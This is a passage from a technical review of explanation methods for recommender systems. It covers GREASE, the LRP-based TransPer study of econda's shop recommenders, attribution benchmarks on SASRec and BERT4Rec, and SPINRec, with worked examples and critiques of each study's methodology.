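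2. For a counterfactual explanation, it starts with all the edges and looks for a small set whose removal pushes the product out of the top $k$ recommendations. For a factual explanation, it first removes the edges of the user and the product and looks for a small set that brings the product back into the top $k$.
3. It adjusts a weight for each edge by gradient descent, rounds the weights to 0 or 1, and keeps the successful solution with the fewest changes.

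In the illustration, suppose a product needs a score above 2.5 to appear in the list. Removing $b$ lowers the score of $c$ to 2, so the counterfactual explanation is that the shop would not have recommended $c$ without the purchase of $b$. Removing $a$ raises the score, so $c$ would stay in the list. GREASE therefore accounts for the change in the average that LRP ignores, but it doesn't divide the score among the purchases.

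Chen and colleagues tested the method on music data from LastFM and business reviews from Yelp. PersonalRank, one of the baselines, changes the edges of the most central nearby nodes first. The table gives the success rate for LightGCN's top ten recommendations, with the average number of changed edges in brackets.

| Data | Method | Removing the item from the list | Bringing it back |
|---|---|---|---|
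| LastFM | Random | 0.19 (5.00) | 0.11 (8.50) |
| | PersonalRank | 0.79 (4.63) | 0.58 (6.68) |
| | GREASE | 0.89 (3.81) | 0.69 (6.21) |
| Yelp | Random | 0.21 (5.39) | 0.16 (7.35) |
| | PersonalRank | 0.82 (4.79) | 0.61 (6.93) |
| | GREASE | 0.91 (3.26) | 0.70 (6.37) |

GREASE succeeded more often and changed fewer edges. But Chen and colleagues chose the limits on the number of changes because these gave GREASE its best results. The algorithm checks the product's rank with the simpler network, which covers two steps of the graph, whereas the recommenders used three. It is unclear from the definitions of the success rates whether Chen and colleagues also checked the rank with the original recommender.

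Chen and colleagues describe GREASE as needing only the recommender's predictions, but the first step requires the recommender's node vectors, which a shop would rarely publish. GREASE also doesn't update the trained vectors when it makes its changes, so the explanation may not describe what the shop would have recommended if the purchase had never happened.

Later work uses graph-based explanations for other purposes. *GNNUERS* (2023) looks for changes to the user–item graph that explain why a recommender serves some groups of users worse than others. *Explaining GNN-based Recommendations in Logic* (Fan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) expresses the reasons for a recommendation as logical rules.

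## Recommendations from customer profiles and shopping histories

An online shop can make recommendations without a graph, using an ordinary neural network that takes one customer's data as input and computes a score for each product. LRP then works much as it does for a text classifier, with purchases, page views and profile fields in place of words.

The most detailed study of such a recommender is *Quantifying Explanations of Neural Networks in E-Commerce Based on LRP* (Nguyen, Krause and colleagues, 2021). It introduces TransPer, a set of LRP-based tools for examining recommenders, and applies it to a jewellery shop and an interior design shop. Both shops used networks from econda, which provides software to online retailers.

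econda retrained the networks regularly, so the study covers several versions of each. The jewellery data consist of 8 batches with an average of 524 customers and 33 interactions per customer. The interior design data consist of 10 batches with an average of 1,004 customers and 64 interactions per customer. Anna Nguyen's dissertation, *Human-Understandable Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), adds that the data come from December 2020 and January 2021, and that each network learned from eleven consecutive days of interactions.

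### Three networks joined into one

A shop has several kinds of data about a customer, and different kinds suit different networks. econda's recommender has three subnetworks:

- **The interaction profile.** Each input stands for something like the purchase of a certain product or an interest in a product category. The subnetwork is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers.
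- **Personal data.** These are facts about the customer that have nothing to do with earlier product interactions. This subnetwork is also a multilayer perceptron.
- **Recent actions.** A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, reads the customer's latest actions in order. The list can have any length.

econda first trained each subnetwork separately, so each can recommend products without the others. It then joined their hidden layers and trained the combined network further, starting from the weights already learned.

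To explain a recommendation, the backward pass starts with the score of the top product. Where the subnetworks meet, each neuron $j$ in the next layer adds up contributions from all three. The basic rule therefore gives subnetwork $s$ the relevance

$$R^{(s)} = \sum_j \sum_{i \in s} \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The subnetworks have no connections to each other below this point, so each one's relevance stays inside it and ends up at its inputs or biases.

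Suppose a ring has a score of 0.8. The profile contributes 0.5, the personal data 0.1, the recent actions 0.3 and the output neuron's bias −0.1. A bias inside the profile subnetwork accounts for 0.1 of the 0.5, and the other two subnetworks have no biases.

| Part of the network | Relevance | Of which inputs | Of which biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction profile | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Personal data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
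| Recent actions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Output bias | −0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A breakdown like this would show a shop which of its data sources mattered for a recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues' method can produce one, but they do not report it for either shop. Their detailed results cover only the jewellery shop's profile subnetwork and may not hold for the combined network, because joint training can change what each subnetwork contributes.

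The same action may also enter the network twice. A ring that a customer bought yesterday probably appears both in the profile and in the list of recent actions. Its relevance is then split between two inputs, and one would have to add the two relevance scores to see how much the purchase mattered.

### Recording the relevance of the biases

TransPer uses the basic rule and also records what each bias receives:

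$$R_{b \leftarrow j} = \frac{b_j}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $b_j$ is the bias of neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the neuron's total including the bias. The shares of the inputs and the bias therefore add up to exactly $R_j$. The bias shares stay where they are, and the rest moves down. Repeating this from the output $y$ to the inputs gives

$$y = R_{\text{in}} + R_{\text{bias}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the total relevance of the inputs and $R_{\text{bias}}$ is the total for all the biases in the network. Arras and colleagues, by contrast, had spread the bias over the inputs in their work on text, which makes this comparison impossible.

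Nguyen and colleagues start the pass from the product's final score, which lies between 0 and 1, and do not name the activation function that produces it. Starting from this score can give contributions the wrong sign. Suppose an input contributes 1 to the output neuron and the bias contributes −2. The total is −1, which a sigmoid turns into a score of 0.27. The rule then gives the input (1/−1) × 0.27 = −0.27 and the bias (−2/−1) × 0.27 = 0.54, so the input appears to have lowered the score when it actually raised it. Starting from the total of −1 instead gives the correct signs, with 1 for the input and −2 for the bias.

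### What bias relevance means for a recommendation

The biases are the same for every customer, so if most of a product's score comes from them, the network would probably have recommended the product to almost anyone. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells to both men and women but trains its network mainly on data from men. The network's biases would then favour men's products, and women would often see these in their recommendations.

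In a linear model this reading is exactly right, since the bias is the score of a customer with an empty profile. In a deep network, the relevance of the biases can differ from one customer to another. Suppose a hidden neuron that raises the score for watches has a bias of 0.5 and a weight of −1 for having bought a watch. If a customer has not bought a watch, the neuron's value is 0.5 and all its relevance goes to the bias. If the customer has bought one, the ReLU sets the neuron to zero and the bias receives no relevance. The first customer's recommendation would look impersonal, although it depended on the customer not having bought a watch.

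Biases in different layers can also cancel, as 0.1 and −0.1 do in the ring example, so a total near zero does not prove that the biases had no effect. A simple additional check is to run the network on an empty profile and see whether it still recommends the same product.

### Individuality, certainty and diversity

TransPer condenses the relevances for one customer into three numbers. All of them assume that the product's score $y$ is positive.

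**Individuality** is the inputs' share of the score:

$$\text{individuality} = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{in}} + R_{\text{bias}}} = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{y}$$

A value of 1 means that the biases had no net effect, and 0 means that the whole score came from them. If the value is above 1, the biases lowered the product's score, but the inputs outweighed them. If it is below 0, the inputs lowered the score, but the biases outweighed them.

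**Certainty** shows how far the inputs agreed with each other. If $R_{\text{in}}^+$ is the sum of the positive input relevances and $R_{\text{in}}^-$ the sum of the negative ones, then

$$\text{certainty} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{in}} / R_{\text{in}}^+ & \text{if } R_{\text{in}} > 0 \\ R_{\text{in}} / R_{\text{in}}^- & \text{if } R_{\text{in}} < 0 \end{cases}$$

The value is 1 if all the relevances have the same sign, and it approaches 0 as the positive and negative ones cancel.

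**Diversity** shows how much a single input stands out. The version that Nguyen and colleagues report uses only positive relevances:

$$\text{diversity} = \max_{r} \left| \frac{r - \mu_r}{\mu_r} \right|$$

Here $r$ runs over the positive relevances and $\mu_r$ is the average of all the others. A second version uses the negative relevances, and a third uses all relevances.

The table applies these definitions to two invented customers of a jewellery shop, each with a recommended ring.

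| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a silver ring | 0.6 | – |
| Interest in rings | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Interest in earrings | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Interest in necklaces | – | 0.2 |
| Interest in watches | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| All biases | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Score of the ring | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Individuality | 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 | 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 |
| Certainty | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 |
| Diversity | (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 5 | (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 0.5 |

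For customer A, the biases raised the ring's score, and one purchase accounts for most of that score. For customer B, the biases lowered the score, and several interests raised it by similar amounts.

The names of the last two measures are misleading. A high diversity means that one input dominates, which is the opposite of what the word suggests. Certainty uses the relevances for only one product. It can be 1 even if ten other products have the same score, so it doesn't measure the network's confidence in its recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues write that diversity shows whether there are clear top predictions, but diversity also uses the relevances for only one product.

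Diversity also depends heavily on very small relevances. If customer A had eight more inputs with a relevance of 0.001 each, the ring's score would hardly change, but diversity would rise from 5 to about 28 because the small values pull down the average. The definition also sets diversity to 0 when only one relevance is positive, so a customer whose only recorded action was buying one ring would have the lowest possible diversity, even though the recommendation depended entirely on that purchase.

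### Which rule finds the most influential input

Nguyen and colleagues chose the basic rule after comparing it with four others on recurrent networks. They set each input neuron to zero in turn and noted which one changed the product's score the most. They then counted how often each rule gave that neuron the highest relevance. For rules with adjustable parameters, they tried the values 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and kept the best combination.

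| Rule | Share of cases in which it found the most influential input |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.980 |
| Epsilon | 0.956 |
| Gamma | 0.908 |
| Alpha-beta | 0.772 |
| Non-negative | 0.504 |

On the multilayer perceptrons, the basic rule found the right input every time. The number of cases is not given, but all five scores are multiples of 1/250, so there were probably 250 cases or a multiple of that. If there were 250, the basic rule beat the epsilon rule by only six.

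The epsilon rule becomes the basic rule as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so it would have scored the same with a small enough value. Its lower score shows only that even the best stabiliser on the list was large enough to change some rankings. The gamma rule also approaches the basic rule as its parameter shrinks. With $\gamma = 0.01$ it changes positive weights by just 1%, so the drop to 0.908 is surprisingly large. Some neurons' contributions may have nearly cancelled, which would let a small change have a large effect.

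The alpha-beta rule may not have had a fair test. According to Samek and colleagues, it conserves relevance only if $\alpha - \beta = 1$. No two values on the list differ by exactly 1, so no combination met this condition if both parameters came from the list. The non-negative rule did worst. It ignores negative contributions, so one would expect this result if some of the most influential inputs lowered the score.

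The comparison uses the leave-one-out score as its standard, which favours rules that measure contributions from zero. This is reasonable for the interaction profile, where a zero means the customer did not buy the product. It is less clearly reasonable for the recurrent network, whose inputs are the coordinates of embedded actions, because setting one coordinate to zero does not remove an action. A rule could also find the most influential coordinate without ranking whole actions correctly.

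The test also checks only the top input. If one input dominates, almost any sensible method will find it, so the perfect score on the multilayer perceptrons may partly reflect an easy task.

### The missing rule for the GRU's gates

A GRU updates its hidden state $h_t$ with each new action $x_t$:

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$

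The update gate $u_t$ controls how much of the old state is replaced, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. Processing each action therefore involves three multiplications involving a gate. Nguyen and colleagues give formulas only for weighted sums with a bias, so they don't show how relevance passes through these multiplications.

This is a serious gap, because Arras and colleagues had found that the treatment of gates determined whether LRP worked on LSTMs at all. The score of 0.980 suggests that the implementation used a workable rule, but doesn't show which one. Nguyen and colleagues published their source code, and anyone repeating the test would have to take the rule from the code.

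### Two groups of jewellery customers

The main case study began with an oddity in the jewellery shop's profile subnetwork, which gave the highest-scoring products almost the same score for some customers but put one product clearly ahead for others. Nguyen and colleagues compared 25 customers of the first kind with 29 of the second. The table gives their results, which are presumably averages.

| Measure | Nearly equal scores | Clear top product | All customers |
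|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Certainty | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Diversity | 1.6 | 143.1 | 65.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the first group's recommendations depended more on the biases. The biases did have a larger effect in that group, but an individuality of 1.27 means that they counted against the recommended product, with a relevance of about −27% of its score. This figure therefore does not support the worry that the network was recommending the same default product to everyone.

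The first two measures together give a rough picture of a typical customer in each group. If the final score is 1, the inputs in favour of the product add up to about 1.73 in the first group, the inputs against it to −0.47, and the biases to −0.27. In the second group, the corresponding values are 1.03, −0.03 and almost 0. (These are approximate, because averages of ratios do not combine exactly.)

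Both groups had inputs in favour of the recommendation, contrary to Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that only the second group did. The first group had plenty of positive relevance, but it was spread over several inputs. Its top input had about 2.6 times the average relevance of the other positive ones, compared with about 144 times in the second group.

To check LRP's ranking, the researchers set the input it ranked most relevant to zero. The product scores barely changed in the example they show from the first group, but the top product's score changed much more in the example from the second. This supports the ranking for the second group. The result for the first group is consistent with many inputs having similar weight, but it does not show that LRP ranked them correctly.

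The table's caption describes the model as recurrent, but according to the text, the results come from the profile subnetwork, which is not recurrent. The text is probably right, since it then discusses product and category inputs, which belong to the profile. Anna Nguyen's dissertation uses nearly the same caption for the comparison of rules, so the wrong caption may be a copying error.

### Products and categories

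The most relevant inputs showed where the difference came from. The profile has inputs for single products, but only for those the network can recommend. It also has inputs for categories, which become active whenever a customer interacts with any product in the category. A customer who looks only at rings that the network can't recommend therefore activates the "rings" category but no single product.

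Every customer in the second group had at least one active product input, and the most relevant input was always one of these. For customers in the first group, only category inputs were active, and their relevances were similar. The network evidently learned much more specific preferences from single products than from categories.

This is the study's most useful finding. The raw profiles alone would have shown that the first group had no active product inputs, but LRP was needed to show that the product inputs outweighed the categories whenever both were present.

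Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving products and categories separate subnetworks, so that the network can make clearer decisions for customers who have only categories. They did not build or test this version, and it might not help, because separating the inputs would not add information. It is hard to predict which ring a customer wants from an interest in rings, so nearly equal scores may be the right response. Another option is to add inputs for products that the shop no longer recommends, which would let the network distinguish between the customers in the first group.

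The paper also does not show whether the first group's recommendations were worse. It presents the case as an explanation of fluctuating recommendation quality, but gives no figures on how often either group clicked on or bought what the network recommended. The margin by which the top product outscored the others does not establish whether it was the right recommendation.

### The interior design shop

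For the interior design shop, Nguyen and colleagues report only a short conclusion, without figures. In the subnetwork for personal data, the biases and a few inputs with unusually high relevance mattered most. They infer from this that customers' interest in buying followed daily trends rather than their past interactions.

Part of this is plausible, since econda trained each network on only eleven days of data and the biases could well have stored which products were popular at the time. But the subnetwork for personal data receives no past interactions, so if the analysis covered only that subnetwork, it could not have shown that past interactions mattered less. That comparison would require the relevance totals of all three subnetworks in the combined network.

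The researchers had several versions of the recommender from different dates, which would allow a more direct test. If the biases reflect daily trends, the products they favour should change between versions in line with the shop's recent sales.

### Who has judged the explanations

The published paper contains no user study, but Anna Nguyen describes a pilot with five data scientists from the two shops. They saw what a customer had done over 30 days and which product the customer bought on the last day. Two fictional job applicants, Claudia and Robert, each named three earlier interactions that supposedly led to the purchase. One applicant's choices were the three interactions with the highest relevance, and the other's were random. The participants had to decide which applicant showed better judgement.

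The dissertation reports no results from this pilot, only lessons for a larger study. Thirty cases per person were too many, a five-point rating scale was finer than necessary, and the shops' own customers should take part. Even if LRP had clearly done best, the pilot would have shown only that LRP's choices seemed plausible to people who know the products, not that the network relied on those choices.

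Nguyen and colleagues also expect TransPer to help shops comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, but they do not specify what the law requires of an explanation. The three measures mainly help the people who maintain a network. A customer who asks why the shop recommended a ring would learn more from the list of relevant purchases than from an individuality score of 0.78.

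The customer data and trained networks belong to econda and its clients, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the tests. The detailed results come from 54 customers of one shop, whom the researchers chose because their scores looked different. These results show how LRP can help investigate a puzzling recommender, but they are too narrow to establish how well LRP explains recommenders in general.

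### Later work

No later study seems to have applied LRP to an online shop's recommender or to click prediction, which estimates whether a user will click on an item. Researchers still assign relevance to past actions, but with other methods. *Explanation Guided Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) describes four ways to score the items in a user's history: gradients, integrated gradients, attention weights and occlusion, which measures how the output changes when part of the input is altered. Testing such scores no longer requires private shop data, since *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation Systems* (2026) compares explanation methods for sequential recommenders by faithfulness and robustness. It also checks whether the methods merely favour recent or popular items.

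## Attribution tests on sequential recommenders

SASRec and BERT4Rec are widely used sequential recommenders built on transformers. Researchers have compared explanation methods on these and other recommenders using public data about films, music, products and short videos. None of the four studies in this section tested LRP, but two tested closely related methods. The architecture of SASRec and BERT4Rec also suggests which LRP rules would apply.

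### A shopping history as a sentence

SASRec, which Kang and McAuley introduced in 2018, looks up an embedding for each item in the history and adds a learned vector for the item's position. It passes the results through a few transformer blocks in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The score of a candidate item $i$ is

$$s_i = h_n \cdot e_i$$

where $h_n$ is the final vector at the last position and $e_i$ is the candidate's embedding.

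BERT4Rec (Sun et al., 2019) attends in both directions. During training, it replaces random items with a mask marker and learns to recover them. To predict the next item, it adds the marker to the end of the history and computes scores from the marker's final vector. *Is attention explanation?* (Baumhauer, 2021) describes both models as having the same parts as a text transformer.

The LRP rules for these parts should therefore carry over, although this is an inference from the architecture, not a tested result. CP-LRP or AttnLRP would handle attention and normalisation, and the epsilon rule would divide the relevance of each input vector between the item and its position. If the candidate's embedding is treated as fixed weights, a single backward pass explains one candidate's score. Starting the pass from $s_a - s_b$ would explain why item $a$ ranked above item $b$.

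The last position needs special care because what it holds depends on the model. Suppose a model with one attention layer and no normalisation recommends a tent to someone who bought boots, a lamp and then a stove. The three purchases add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the tent's score through attention, and the skip connection adds another 1 from the last position. In SASRec the last position holds the stove, so the stove would receive 1.3 of the total of 2. In BERT4Rec it holds the mask marker, so the 1 would go to the marker and its position. That amount would be the same for every customer with a history of this length, and an explanation that showed only purchases would leave out half of the score.

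### A test with two models

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey and colleagues try to keep the deletion test from producing unfamiliar inputs by training each recommender twice:

1. They train model A on complete histories and use it to score every past interaction.
2. They train model B, which has the same architecture, on histories in which each interaction has a 5% chance of becoming a zero vector.
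3. They rank the interactions in each test history by their scores from model A and divide them into 20 groups of equal size.
4. They mask one group at a time in the input of model B and record the predicted probability of the target, averaged over the test histories.
5. They calculate the correlation between the groups' average scores and these probabilities.

A correlation of −1 is best, because masking the groups with higher scores should leave a lower probability.

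The correlation does not show how large the effects are. If three groups have average scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking each one leaves probabilities of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80, the correlation is −1. It is also −1 if the probabilities are 0.7990, 0.7996 and 0.8000, although masking then has almost no effect.

Model B was also trained on histories with random gaps, whereas the test removes the most important interactions together. The test histories therefore match its training data in the number of missing interactions but not in their pattern. Models A and B are separate networks and may rely on different parts of a history, so a poor result could come from that difference rather than from a bad explanation.

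### Results of the benchmark

The benchmark covers ten attribution methods and five architectures: a convolutional network (CNN), a plain transformer, SASRec, BERT4Rec and TimeSliver, which produces its own explanations. On KuaiRand-1k, which contains histories from a short-video app, the models predict whether a user will watch the latest video for at least 18 seconds. Pandey and colleagues used 100 of the dataset's 1,000 users, with histories of 100 or 1,000 interactions. On MovieLens-1M, the models predict the next film from up to 200 earlier ones.

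| Model | Method | KuaiRand, 100 | KuaiRand, 1,000 | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Random scores | −0.071 | 0.064 | −0.012 |
| CNN | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| CNN | GradientSHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| CNN | DeepLIFT | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| CNN | KernelSHAP | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| CNN | LIME | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| CNN | Grad-CAM | 0.067 | 0.458 | 0.021 |
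| Plain transformer | Attention Tracing | 0.930 | 0.178 | −0.951 |
| Plain transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention Tracing | 0.375 | 0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention Tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| TimeSliver | Its own scores | −0.961 | −0.888 | −0.841 |

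GradientSHAP averages gradients over several sampled inputs. KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the effects of random masks. Grad-CAM weights the CNN's last feature layer by its gradients. Attention Tracing follows raw attention weights through the layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The tenth method, DeepLIFT-SHAP, averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference inputs and got the same scores as DeepLIFT.

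Integrated gradients was the only method on the CNN to stay below −0.9 throughout. Pandey and colleagues also recommend GradientSHAP, but on MovieLens it did worse than LIME and KernelSHAP. Raw attention was unreliable. Its +0.93 on the plain transformer means the predicted probability was highest after masking the interactions with the most attention, possibly because attention has no sign, so an interaction that counts against the target can get as much attention as one that counts in its favour.

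The table gives results for integrated gradients and the other general-purpose methods only on the CNN, which is a large gap. The CNN is also fairly easy to explain. Its three convolutional layers combine at most seven neighbouring interactions, and the network then averages the results over the whole history. Interactions far apart can affect each other only in the small network after the averaging. Some of the agreement between methods may therefore come from the model's simplicity, as it did on Ancona and colleagues' shallow text network.

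Pandey and colleagues attribute Grad-SAM's failure on long histories to the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly as the number of interactions grows. This can't be the whole explanation, because SASRec and BERT4Rec also use a softmax and Grad-SAM worked well on both with 1,000 interactions. The correlation on the plain transformer also did not worsen steadily as histories got longer. It was −0.946 for 300 interactions, −0.368 for 500 and −0.666 for 750.

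### Noise, recency and popularity

To test stability, Pandey and colleagues replaced 5% to 25% of each history with zeros, recomputed the scores and correlated them with the original scores for the remaining interactions. No method got worse by more than 25%. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT-SHAP were the most stable. DeepLIFT was among the more sensitive methods on both datasets, which is surprising because DeepLIFT-SHAP is almost the same calculation with reference inputs very close to zero.

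Stable attribution scores are a weak sign of faithfulness. If we remove one of two similar tents from a customer's purchase history, the recommender may depend more on the other, and a faithful score for that tent should then change.

The researchers also checked whether the methods simply favour recent interactions. Integrated gradients and TimeSliver gave roughly equal scores to all parts of the KuaiRand histories, but on MovieLens both gave higher scores to recent films. A method with a built-in preference for recent items would have scored them higher on both datasets. The even scores on KuaiRand may be partly due to the CNN averaging over all positions.

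Pandey and colleagues tested whether the scores simply track popularity by correlating each item's average score with its frequency in the training data. Among the methods that had passed the masking test, the correlations lay between −0.146 and 0.110, so the scores don't just measure how common an item is. They conclude that the scores reflect true user preferences, but the test does not establish this, because a recommender can favour popular candidates through its output layer whatever scores the past items receive.

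### DeepLIFT and its relation to LRP

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, then divides the difference between the two outputs. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its difference from the reference, and the bias cancels. For an activation function $g$, DeepLIFT's basic rule multiplies these contributions by

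$$\frac{g(z) - g(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's total for the real input and $z^0$ is its total for the reference. The corresponding ratio in LRP is $g(z)/z$. The two are equal when $z^0$ and $g(0)$ are both zero. An all-zero reference satisfies the first condition in every layer if the network has no biases, and the ReLU and tanh satisfy the second.

The methods can still agree when there are biases. The table uses the neuron from the beginning, with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, a ReLU, and a reference of zero for both inputs.

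| Bias | Output | Output for the reference | Basic LRP rule | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6, −1 and 1 for the bias | 6, −1 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 6, −1 and −2 for the bias | 3.6, −0.6 |

In the first row, the neuron is active for both the real input and the reference, so the input scores match. In the second row, the neuron is inactive for the reference, so DeepLIFT multiplies the contributions by 3/5, and they add up to the whole output of 3.

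DeepLIFT can also give a score to an input that switched a neuron off. In the jewellery example, buying a watch switched off a hidden neuron, so LRP passes no relevance through it. The neuron outputs 0.5 for the reference customer, who has no purchases, so DeepLIFT assigns −0.5 to the watch purchase before multiplying by the weights of later layers.

The benchmark ran DeepLIFT with a zero reference on a CNN with ReLUs, which is close to the setting where DeepLIFT agrees with LRP. Given DeepLIFT's correlations of −0.976, −0.934 and −0.799, LRP would plausibly also do reasonably well on that network. But the CNN contains normalisation layers, and the paper doesn't explain how DeepLIFT was applied to them. The benchmark also combines the scores for each embedding's coordinates with an L2 norm, which discards their signs, whereas LRP normally sums the scores. The DeepLIFT results provide no evidence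 about how LRP would do on SASRec and BERT4Rec, because that would depend on the rules used for attention.

### Gradient methods on SASRec and BERT4Rec

*Post-hoc explanations for sequential recommendation systems* (Ye, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Barcelona, tests gradient methods on the two transformers, filling part of the gap left by the benchmark. Ye adapted a deletion test from LXR, an explanation method for recommenders that trains a separate network to identify the important items in a history. The test removes past items step by step and records whether the recommended item stays in the top five. The table gives the area under the resulting curve on MovieLens. Jaccard similarity does not use the recommender and scores a past item by how many users it shares with the recommended one.

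| Method | SASRec: most relevant first (lower is better) | SASRec: least relevant first (higher is better) | BERT4Rec: most relevant first (lower is better) | BERT4Rec: least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.300 | 0.721 | 0.354 | 0.739 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.124 | 0.868 | 0.165 | 0.823 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.136 | 0.841 | 0.168 | 0.842 |
| Occlusion | 0.127 | 0.867 | 0.250 | 0.780 |
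| LIME | 0.131 | 0.869 | 0.162 | 0.767 |

All four attribution methods beat Jaccard similarity by a wide margin on SASRec. Ye concludes that integrated gradients is consistently best at finding the most influential items, but on BERT4Rec, LIME scored slightly better here and also beat it on Amazon and Yelp data. Occlusion was much weaker on BERT4Rec than on SASRec. This method resembles the leave-one-out score used as the standard in the TransPer study, so a different standard might have changed that study's ranking of LRP rules.

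In one of Ye's examples, SASRec recommended *Mulan* to a user. Removing *A Bug's Life*, *Titanic* and *Back to the Future* from the user's 48 films lowered *Mulan*'s score from 7.02 to 3.15 and pushed it out of the top ten. Ye takes this as proof that the attribution scores reflect causes. However, GradientSHAP had given *Titanic* a negative score, so removing it should have raised *Mulan*'s score. Ye also does not compare the result with the effect of removing three random films.

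In a University of Edinburgh thesis, Baumhauer uses attention rollout, which accounts for skip connections, to argue that attention can explain these models after all. With one attention block, rollout's ranking of past items had an average correlation of at least 0.96 with a ranking by gradient norm for both models on four datasets. With three blocks, the correlation for SASRec fell to 0.71 on two Amazon datasets. Correlations with absolute Shapley values were much lower, between 0.12 and 0.58 with one block.

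A gradient norm measures sensitivity, so agreement between attention and gradient norms does not establish that attention is faithful. Baumhauer's deletion test is better evidence. Removing items in order of attention changed the predictions faster than removing them at random, and about as fast as removing them in order of gradient norm.

These results seem to conflict with the benchmark, where raw attention on SASRec had a correlation of only −0.032 on MovieLens. But Baumhauer measured how much the probabilities of all next items changed, while Pandey and colleagues measured the probability of one target. An item can have a large effect on the predictions while lowering the target's probability. In one of Baumhauer's examples, SASRec predicted *Goldfinger* for a user who had watched *E.T.* Attention rollout rated *E.T.* as important, but *E.T.* had a negative Shapley value, meaning it had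 lowered the score of *Goldfinger*. LRP's signed scores could in principle distinguish items that raise the target's score from items that lower it.

### SPINRec: comparing a customer with other customers

Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, tested explanations for recommenders that take an unordered list of past items. Their method, SPINRec, adapts integrated gradients. An all-zero baseline gives no score to items that the customer never bought, just as LRP gives them no relevance. SPINRec therefore uses the histories of other, randomly chosen users as baselines. If $x$ is the customer's history and $z$ is another user's, with a 1 for every item bought, the score of item $i$ is

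$$m_i = (x_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z + t(x - z)\big)\, dt$$

In the earlier linear example, a user who bought only boots (weight 2) scores 2, and a user who bought only a tent (weight −3) scores −3. When the first user is compared with the second, the boots receive 1 × 2 = 2 and the missing tent receives (−1) × (−3) = 3. These add up to 5, the difference between the two scores.

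SPINRec computes one set of scores for each sampled user and keeps the set that does best on a chosen fidelity measure. Results stopped improving at about ten sampled users. The table gives the top-five deletion measure (lower is better) on MovieLens for matrix factorisation, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and neural collaborative filtering (NCF). The matrix factorisation model computes the user's embedding from past items, so attribution can assign scores to those items. FIA estimates each item's effect with influence functions.

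| Method | Matrix factorisation | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.210 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients without sampling | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |

DeepSHAP, which propagates scores the same way as DeepLIFT, beat LXR on all three models although it needs no training. It is the most similar to LRP of the methods compared here, but it again differs in using reference inputs.

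SPINRec's lead is harder to interpret because SPINRec picks the best of its sampled explanations using the same kind of measure as the tests. Averaging the samples instead would show how much the new baselines help by themselves. The deletion measures also remove only items the customer had bought, so they cannot check the scores of items the customer had not bought, such as the tent's score of 3.

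Barkan and colleagues also tested short explanations like those a shop might show a customer. After they removed the four past films that SPINRec ranked highest, the recommended film was still in the top five for 69% of users with the VAE and 91% with matrix factorisation. So for most users, the films left off the list were enough to support the same recommendation.
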